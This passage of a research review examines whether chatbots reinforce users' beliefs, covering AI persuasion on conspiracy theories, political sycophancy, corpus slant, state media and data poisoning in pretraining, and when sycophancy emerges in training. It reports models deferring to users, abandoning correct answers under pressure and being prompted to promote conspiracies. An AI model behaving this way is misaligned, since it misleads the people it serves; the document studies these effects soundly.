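| Participants told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
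| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly less effective than the original, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and 11.8 points after a single message written for each person, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. About 23 per cent of those who began the full conversation thinking their theory was more likely true than false ended it thinking the opposite.

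These results support Williams's point about knowledge more than the point about politeness. When told only to inform, the model made much less effort to build rapport, yet belief fell just as far. Belief fell further among participants who trusted AI, but it still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust. The conversations also reduced belief among people who said that most of their friends and family shared it.

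These studies show that a model can move people towards the mainstream when it is instructed to counter their beliefs. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and may never raise the opposing evidence. In the version closest to ordinary use, the model only had to inform people, but it was still required to supply counterarguments. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, so the most committed believers may be missing from the samples.

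The method doesn't depend on a large body of existing rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes similar conversations soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief in the new conspiracy theories about each event. There was also suggestive evidence that, one to two months later, participants were more sceptical of conspiracy theories about another crisis.

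A model can use the same technique to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects. People rated the model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory.

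Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, while belief still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against one. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Williams's argument therefore seems to hold only if developers want their models to be accurate and succeed in making them so. Truth had some advantage even without the accuracy instruction, since very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory, but on average arguments for and against were about equally persuasive.

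A model's output may also influence people without containing an argument. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on a study in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. If everyone gets suggestions with the same slant, the suggestions would push them all in the same direction.

### When the model knows who is asking

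Matthews's argument depends on most people asking questions without giving the model much context. That becomes less likely as developers encourage users to share their profession, values and other personal details, and as chatbots retain information from earlier conversations.

Early studies suggested that what users reveal about their views would affect chatbots' answers. In 2023 Tomo Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it about politicians and news outlets. Users on the left got more positive statements about left-leaning figures, and users on the right about right-leaning ones. At the LREC conference in 2024, Jan Nehring and colleagues reported that all five chatbots they tested tended to agree with opinionated messages.

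Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested newer models and separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of the user's identity. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about American policy, each with some evidence for both the left and the right. Sometimes the model received a description of the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", and sometimes the user gave an opinion with no clues to their identity. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

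A description of the user moved all 13 models towards the politics it suggested, even though the user had expressed no view. The gap between shifts to the right and shifts to the left was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. When users stated an opinion, Llama 3.3, which responded little to descriptions, had the largest gap at 10.3 points, while Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. The two kinds of susceptibility had a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi look fairly robust.

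Some of this is closer to stereotyping than to reinforcement. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's comment moved 6.9 points to the right, towards the typical conservative view and against what the user had said.

Users may find such shifts hard to notice. The judges found that comments left out one side's facts or arguments 9 per cent of the time when the model knew nothing about the user, 20 per cent when it knew only their political type and 28 per cent when it knew only their opinion.

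The instructions probably contributed to the size of these shifts. Fu and colleagues told the models that they were writing for a user with the given background but must not mention it, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to write for that audience. The scores also came from models, two of which judged some of their own comments, and on a sample of 100 comments they agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.63). Still, the results suggest that the yes-or-no questions used by Adas and colleagues, on which a stated belief had little effect, may miss a lot. In a 200-word comment, a model can keep the same verdict but change what it emphasises.

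*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with people's real conversation histories, which are messier than written descriptions. The models explained ten political topics to each participant, with and without access to that person's past conversations. Participants saw the two explanations in random order and rated how closely each reflected their views. The history made explanations reflect participants' views more closely only when the model could accurately infer their politics. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and spreadsheets may therefore get much the same political answers as a new user, though participants tended to rate the models' guesses about their politics as at least somewhat accurate.

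These findings are compatible with Burn-Murdoch's. Fu and colleagues measured how far an answer moves when the model learns something about the user, while Burn-Murdoch looked at whether users hear views more moderate than their own. An answer can move several points towards a conservative user's opinion and still be more moderate than it.

Developers could limit the effect by keeping chatbots from using personal information when they answer political questions. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, suggested a less drastic option to Fortune (2025), in which a chatbot begins with a fairly generic answer and lets the conversation shape what follows.

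### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

Developers test their models for political slant, but these tests provide less evidence about whether models reinforce users' beliefs. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether it treats them differently. In November 2025 it published results from an automated version of this test that used thousands of prompts. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI had said a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its previous models. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

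The scores depend on what counts as fair treatment, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A Claude model graded the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded answers to 250 prompts instead. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

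A model can score well on such a test and still reinforce beliefs. For example, a conservative might ask for the case against a carbon tax and a progressive for the case in favour. A model that writes both equally well treats the two sides evenly, but it gives each user arguments for what they already think. Anthropic's evaluation partly addresses this by also measuring how well answers engage with opposing perspectives, but detecting deference still requires a sycophancy test.

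### Why policy questions and personal disputes differ

A model can have a steady slant on public policy and still take the user's side in a quarrel with a flatmate. One likely reason is that it starts with much more confidence about the policy than about the quarrel. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that hearing the user's side multiplies the odds of the model agreeing by four, either because the model treats it as evidence or because it has learned to defer. If the user denies that humans are warming the climate, and the model would otherwise agree once in a hundred times, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, and the model agrees about 4 per cent of the time. If the user asks who was right in an argument about the washing-up, the model may start at even odds, and it then agrees 80 per cent of the time. The same tendency could therefore be barely noticeable on one topic and decisive on another.

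Some of that 80 per cent may be reasonable. The pretraining corpus contains a great deal about climate change but nothing about the flatmate, so the user's account is the only evidence the model has about the quarrel. If each flatmate described it from their own point of view, a model that treated each account as accurate would tell both that they were right, even if it had no tendency to defer to users. Researchers could measure deference separately by writing one neutral account of the quarrel and varying only which flatmate the user claims to be.

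Training probably widens the difference. Companies measure whether their models are politically even-handed and can expect bad publicity if they are not. But when a user asks about a household dispute, such as one over the washing-up, only that user checks the answer, and they have heard only their own side. Shapira and colleagues' analysis also implies that preference training amplifies agreement most where a question has no settled answer.

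If this explanation is right, models should also defer more to users on policy questions where the evidence is mixed. The results so far fit that prediction. Adas and colleagues found that stating a belief about climate change made little difference to the models' answers, whereas Fu and colleagues found large shifts with news items that deliberately gave both sides some support. But the two experiments used different models, prompts and kinds of answer. A better test would put settled and unsettled questions to the same models in the same format, and change only the information they are given about the user.

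## Does the one-sidedness of web text reach the model?

If the corpus view is right, opinions in the pretraining text should turn up in the model's answers. Researchers have tested this by comparing the opinions in the two, and by changing the text to see whether the answers change. Both methods have found effects, but nearly all of them are slants that are the same for every user. The corpus view also has to explain why answers change to match what each user believes. That explanation depends on how people online reply to each other, which researchers have measured much less well.

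### What the corpora contain

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their corpora are public and do not overlap, so a political lean found in all three could not come from one shared dataset. They randomly sampled about 200,000 documents from most of the collections and 500,000 from Dolma 3, the main corpus for Olmo 3, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its wording, the positions it took and what it covered or left out.

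| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
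| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, although more than nine documents in ten were neutral. The fine-tuning collections contained less political content than the pretraining corpora, but that content leaned further left. Because those collections consist of prompts and answers, their stronger lean is weak evidence of what people write on the web.

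The labels are imperfect. On American news articles that people had already labelled, Ceron and colleagues' method correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from Dolma 3, the figures were 89 and 81 per cent. Missing more of the left-leaning documents would make the true ratios higher than the table shows. The method also gave a political label to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles, an error that is harder to allow for. Ordinary web pages should be easier to recognise as neutral, but there are so many of them that mislabelling even one in fifty would account for about a third of the documents labelled political in Dolma 3.

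As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from news outlets with a known lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the matched pages in the three corpora that record web addresses. This supports the finding that the corpora lean left but does not show how far, because the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and the count covered only pages the method had already labelled as political.

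The study also doesn't show what share of political documents argue for one side, because its neutral category combines balanced articles about politics with recipes and football reports. Most of the neutral documents were not about politics, so balanced political writing may be uncommon, but the study did not count it separately.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including migration, environmental protection and the welfare state. For each issue, the score for the data was

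(documents in support − documents opposed) / (sum of the two).

They scored the models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as that all parents should get free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement in 72 forms and sampled 30 answers to each form. The average correlation between a model and its data was 0.88 across seven pairings. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the stages of Olmo 3, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so chance could explain it. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

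A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence about causes. The interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so even the significant results are imprecise. Support counts as left-leaning on four of the issues, such as welfare, and as right-leaning on the other four, such as restricting migration. A corpus and a model that both lean left will tend to support the first four and oppose the rest, which gives a high correlation even if the model follows the data only in its overall lean.

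The corpora are also so alike that a match cannot show which one a model learned from. Their scores on the eight issues have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. If a model has a correlation of 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus has one of 0.96 with a second corpus, then the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least

0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.96²)) = 0.71,

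even if the model never saw a word of it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause. The similarity is informative in another way, though. The builders of these corpora filtered the web differently, and the text still came out with much the same politics, which suggests that the choice of quality filter makes little difference to a corpus's overall lean.

Even if the cause were proven, this would be evidence about slant rather than about whether models reinforce users' beliefs, because the voting-advice statements came with no information about a user. A corpus that leans left should, if anything, make a model contradict users on the right.

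The slant of a model's answers may vary with the subject a user asks about, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents tended to cover different subjects. Left-leaning documents more often dealt with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. When users ask about gun laws, the answer may be shaped by the people who write most about the subject, whether the users support or oppose gun control.

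*Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test that could detect reinforcement. The test records a model's position on survey questions, then adds politically loaded terms, a slanted premise or a biography of the user, and checks whether the position moves towards the politics the addition suggests. Researchers would have to run such a test on models trained on different text to connect the result to the training data.

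### Changing the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of the second kind. They took copies of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (an older type of model that fills in missing words), and further pretrained each copy on one of six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news or Reddit. They then placed every copy on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10.

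The copies generally moved toward the political leaning of their new text. The largest shift Feng and colleagues describe was in a copy of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts. Its social score went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most shifts were small. Training RoBERTa on Reddit posts changed its social score by 1.60 points on average, and training it on news changed it by 0.64. In a further comparison, text from after Donald Trump's rise usually left the model further from the centre than older text did, so a model may reflect how divided people are as well as which way they lean.

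Both models were far smaller than today's, and each copy was trained on one side's writing, whereas a normal corpus mixes the sides. The experiment shows that partisan text can give a model a slant. To reinforce what users already believe, a single model trained on all six collections would have to answer left-leaning users as the left-leaning copy does and right-leaning users as the right-leaning copy does.

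More recent experiments have used state media, which are easier to trace than ordinary opinion because governments distribute the same wording to many outlets. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages that also appear in articles scripted by the Chinese government or distributed through an official app. It found matches in 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text reached the corpus after somebody copied it to another site.

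Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state-controlled news by further pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same English-language fine-tuning. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on the most scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy.

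The second set shows that the wording of the scripted articles had an effect beyond their subject matter, which makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Waight and colleagues do not know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models. They looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government in 75.3 per cent of pairs. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about half. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments in the local language where the press was less free. The researchers repeated these tests on the newest commercial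 models available when the paper came out and got similar results.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that one-sided text makes a model's answers match the user's views. The same model has one slant in Chinese and another in English, so people in China and in Britain who ask the same question may each get an answer close to what their own media report. But the answer depends on the user's language, not their opinion, so a Chinese dissident who writes in Chinese also gets the favourable answer. The text also does not come from confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense, because a propaganda office knows that it is presenting one side.

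Which publishers allow their pages into a corpus can matter as much as what people write. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state-funded or state-run news outlets in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. They separated outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT, from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent by 2025. The last jump, which began in late 2024, happened mainly because independent publishers started blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from controlled outlets changed much less.

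The 93 per cent figure depends partly on classification. Li and colleagues applied labels from 2025 to every year, and the American government's international broadcasters had just moved from independent to controlled in those labels. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. All state media together made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages by 2025, so the change may make little difference to a model's English answers. State media's share is much higher in smaller languages, reaching 7.8 per cent in Belarusian and 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, though some of those pages come from independent outlets. Li and colleagues showed that when a model looks up a country's state media before answering a question about disputed territory, its answer moves towards that country's claim, but they did not train a model on this text.

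A small share of the training text can shift a base model, but the shift may not survive later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included text always favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The most they added was 0.1% of the training text. In their biggest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that amount raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, measured by which of two otherwise identical statements the model gave a higher probability. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, only 2.6 points remained. Smaller models kept more of the shift.

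In Llama 2, by contrast, the lean towards the Chinese government was clear after fine-tuning. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Waight and colleagues added their documents at the end of pretraining, to a model trained on little Chinese text, and then fine-tuned it in English, so little in the later training would displace what the model had learned in Chinese. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models in the same language as the planted text. If this explanation is right, slants from web text should last longest in languages and on subjects that developers' fine-tuning data barely cover.

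### Whether people online mostly reply to those who agree

Text can clearly give a model a slant. Whether web conversations can also teach it to agree depends on h, the share of repliers in the same camp as the person they answer. If web conversation is an echo chamber, where people mostly talk to others who share their views, h is high.

How one-sided web text is depends on the platform. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli et al., 2021) compared over 100 million pieces of content about topics such as gun control, abortion and vaccination. Clusters of like-minded users dominated interactions on Facebook and Twitter, and Facebook users were more segregated in the news they consumed than Reddit users. The pattern can reverse on Reddit. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* found that, in discussions of the 2016 election, supporters of Donald Trump and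 Hillary Clinton answered the other side more often than if they had replied at random. Clinton supporters were especially keen to answer Trump supporters.

A model trained on like-minded Facebook groups would thus learn that a reply usually agrees with the post above it, while one trained on the Reddit discussions would learn to expect disagreement, at least about elections. Open corpora contain a lot of text from Reddit and probably much less from Facebook, where many posts are visible only to people who log in. Models may therefore be trained less on the conversations most likely to teach them to agree.

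Election threads are a special case. People join a forum for gardeners, new parents or patients with a particular illness because they have something in common, and many replies there offer help or sympathy. Even in election threads, people may agree with a comment from a supporter of the other side, and members of the same party sometimes disagree. To measure agreement directly, someone has to read the replies. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues did this in 2021 for DEBAGREEMENT, a collection of about 43,000 comment-reply pairs from Reddit, labelled as agreement, disagreement or neither. It covers five communities, including ones for Brexit, climate change and the two main American parties. The collection is useful for training a program to recognise disagreement, but its communities are too few and too political to show how often people agree across a whole corpus.

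Conversation may also be a small part of a model's training data. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on only 3.4 per cent of nearly 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most open corpora. Their method looked for signs of common commenting software, so it may have missed some forums, and the builders of some corpora add Reddit separately. Still, most pages contain no exchanges between people, so a base model must learn how one person responds to another from a minority of its text. The political arguments that researchers have studied are a small part of that minority.

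A base model could learn to go along with its prompt even if people on the web never agreed with each other. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt. When a web page states something as a fact, the rest of the page usually treats it as true, because the same author wrote both parts. Learning to predict such pages would teach a model to accept what it has just read. To test whether agreement between people also matters, researchers could train one small model on each of two sets of discussion threads. Both sets would contain the same opinions in the same proportions, but one would have more agreeing replies. If the deference comes from conversation, only the model trained on more agreeing replies should side with whoever wrote the prompt.

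### Whether models look for evidence as people do

Models might also absorb the confirmation bias in how people test their ideas. To measure this, Jhaveri and colleagues had each model play 80 games of their version of Wason's number task, with up to 45 rounds per game. They used Wason's ratio of tests that conflicted with the model's current guess to tests that fitted it.

The ratio was below one for every model, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly tried numbers that fit their guess. In Wason's study, the students whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79. The comparison is loose, because the models had to state a guess before every test and played with different rules. Models with higher ratios tended to find more of the rules, and success ranged from 6 per cent of games for the weakest model to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

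Two kinds of instruction that help people also helped some of the models. One told the model to pick a property of its last example and try the opposite. The other asked it to find two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX leaves out. A set that fails one rule then counts as an example of the other, which may make it more natural to try. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised success from 42 to 56 per cent on average, but this average applies to the six models that reasoned at length before answering. For the five that answered directly, average success was 19 per cent without help, 25 per cent with the first instruction and 13 per cent with the second. (Three of the eleven models were the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off.)

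With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models solved more games but did not test more critically. The largest model's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can apparently make up for one-sided testing with better guesses.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words, partly because models have very likely read about the original task. A model might see the names of a bat, a bird and a small primate when the hidden rule is "animals". If it guesses "vertebrates", naming more vertebrates will always get a yes. It has to name something like a beetle to discover that the guess is too narrow. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

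The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 per cent of games, and the best model without extended reasoning found it in 41 per cent. In three of the reasoning models, 24 to 39 per cent of tests were positive, meaning that the model predicted they would fit its guess, compared with 66 to 82 per cent in the models without extended reasoning. Models with a smaller share of positive tests generally found the rule more often (rank correlation −0.78). However, GPT-5-Nano, a reasoning model, solved only 12 per cent of games, fewer than any model without extended reasoning. Newer models have overtaken most of those in both studies, so the success rates are probably out of date.

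Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias", but they follow Klayman and Ha in treating positive testing as a mistake only when the guess is narrower than the rule. They designed their games to produce this situation and found that, for almost all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns. Jhaveri and colleagues mention the same caveat and reply that their rules were generally broad. Both studies therefore show how models behave when positive testing is a poor strategy, but provide less evidence of how often it harms them elsewhere.

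Models may have picked up this habit from people, but Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests another explanation. If looking where one expects a yes is usually efficient, a system might learn to do it however it was trained to solve problems, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently. The habit might also come from predicting text. After the words "I think the rule is even numbers, for example", an author almost always gives some even numbers. A model that continues in the same way gives an illustration when the game calls for a test.

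One-sided writing is a different behaviour from one-sided testing. Opinion columns, the main evidence for the corpus view, present their writers' conclusions but rarely the questions they asked to reach them. Pages that describe Wason's experiment explain how to avoid the mistake, so a model that copied them closely ought to do better than the students. Fine-tuning can also reduce one-sided testing. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on transcripts of games played with the first of the two instructions. The models then tested more critically without being told to, and improved somewhat on an unfamiliar task that involved working out which objects switch on a machine.

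Even so, pretraining may have a lasting influence on how a model reasons. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar scores than models that shared the same fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

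This points to pretraining, but not specifically to human bias in the text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training data, and any of these differences could have affected their scores. A direct test would pretrain the same model on different corpora and then fine-tune every copy identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this and rejected it as too expensive. It should be affordable for models as small as the ones Graf and colleagues trained, although very small models may be too weak to play Wason's game.

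## At which stage of training does agreement with the user appear?

Testing the same model after each stage of training can help show when a chatbot learned to agree with users. If it learned this from web text, the base model should already do it. Agreement should instead rise mainly during preference training if the model learned it from human approval. But companies seldom release intermediate versions of their models, and early comparisons of base models with finished ones gave conflicting results.

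In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that base models in Google's PaLM family with 62 billion parameters or more tended to agree with the user. Agreement grew with size, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it further. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist gave OpenAI's base models some of the questions from Perez and colleagues' biography test. The base models hardly agreed with the user at any size, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly did.

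Several groups have since tested open models, some of which have published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training. The groups still reach different conclusions, mostly because they tested different kinds of agreement.

### Three open models at every checkpoint

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published scores for every checkpoint of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used the biography test and two newer tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT.

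SycEval measures whether a model abandons a right answer. The researchers asked 500 school maths problems and 500 medical questions. Whenever the model answered correctly, another model made up a wrong answer and support for it. The researchers then presented the wrong answer to the tested model in four versions: as a plain assertion, with a claim of expertise, with an explanation, and with a citation to a paper that does not exist. They gave each version once as a reply to the model's answer and once in a fresh prompt, before the question, for eight trials per question. The score is the share of trials in which the model changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

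ELEPHANT covers personal advice, where there is often no right answer. It includes 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in all 2,000. A judge model records whether each reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without challenge. The score in the table averages four such rates.

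| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
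| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in Olmo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

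The 92 per cent figure understates the differences between the stages because it is measured from zero, while a neutral model would score 50 on opinions. Measured from 50, Tülu 3's lean after SFT was 83 per cent of its later lean, and Olmo 3's was 68 per cent of its final lean. Most of the rest of Olmo 3's lean came from the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which added 11.7 points. Neither web text nor human approval obviously explains that rise. SmolLM3 is also puzzling, because its agreement with opinions had reached 96 per cent before SFT, in an extra stage of training on reasoning examples.

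The SycEval results differ by subject, which the averages do not show. On maths problems, the final versions abandoned far fewer right answers than the base models, for example 25 per cent instead of 66 for SmolLM3. On medical questions, they abandoned more in two of the three families: 80 per cent instead of 66 for SmolLM3, and 72 instead of 61 for Tülu 3. A trained model can redo a calculation and find that the user is wrong, but it has no comparable way to check an invented medical paper. The average may therefore have fallen more because the models improved at arithmetic than because their resistance to users increased.

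Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the model began with a wrong answer and the rebuttal gave the right one. Base models switched in 65 to 73 per cent of these trials, roughly as often as they switched from right to wrong. They seem to accept whichever answer the rebuttal gives. By the end of training, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 switched to right answers over 30 percentage points more often than to wrong ones, but for Olmo 3 the difference was only 4 points.

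ELEPHANT scores rose most at SFT, though it is hard to know how much of the rise is flattery, because SFT teaches a model to write like a polite assistant, offering sympathy and avoiding blunt instructions. On the advice questions, human volunteers validated the asker in 19 per cent of replies, base models in 37 to 47 per cent and models after SFT in 65 to 84 per cent. The base-model figures cover only the 15 to 48 per cent of replies that a judge found both coherent and relevant. Accepting the user's premise was already common before SFT and changed much less during it.

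Another part of ELEPHANT gives the model each party's account of the same conflict and asks for a verdict on each. The final version of Tülu 3 found both parties not at fault in 99.7 per cent of 1,591 pairs. Olmo 3's base model did the same in 98.6 per cent of pairs because it found nearly everyone not at fault, while SmolLM3's base model blamed nearly everyone. A model that always finds the user not at fault has a slant towards leniency rather than deference, even though every user is told that they were right.

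### Searching the training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues then tried to trace the behaviour to particular datasets. Each layer of a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers twice for each of 450 items from the biography test, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. Their "sycophancy direction" is the average difference between the two.

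To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the models' internal states and had a judge score the replies for sycophancy out of 100. The score rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for Olmo 3. They then ran samples of every available training dataset through the final models and measured how far each sample shifted the internal state along the direction.

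SFT data and preference data had similar average scores. Preference data scored higher for Olmo 3, SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3, and the two tied for SmolLM3. Pretraining text scored lower in every case, though that comparison is less reliable because web pages and chat answers differ in format. SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy.

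I would be a mistake to read these scores as a count of flattering answers.

For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the top-scoring dataset consists of ordinary maths word problems, such as working out how much Mr Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool. High-scoring text tends to contain cheerful words like "glad" and "fun" and describe people by name. When the researchers pushed a model hard along the direction, it tended to answer "Agree" even when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree". The direction therefore seems to track a pleasant, affirmative tone as well as deference.

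Counting examples also does not account for preference training, which rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. A small but consistent difference can therefore matter more than the average tone of the data. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones.

Yang and colleagues also point out that developers often use leading chatbots to write their SFT data, and those chatbots have already been through preference training. A model could therefore learn a habit at SFT that human approval first produced in another company's model. As a partial check, the researchers scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit votes. It scored below both the SFT and the preference data, but this isn't conclusive because the raters who trained the leading chatbots may have had different tastes from Reddit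 voters.

### Firmness and push

Yao and colleagues argued in October 2026 that counting changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim influences a model with the model's initial confidence. They measured both in 13 checkpoints from five model families, using the probability each checkpoint gave to each option in multiple-choice questions.

Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before anyone makes a claim:

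firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

Push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

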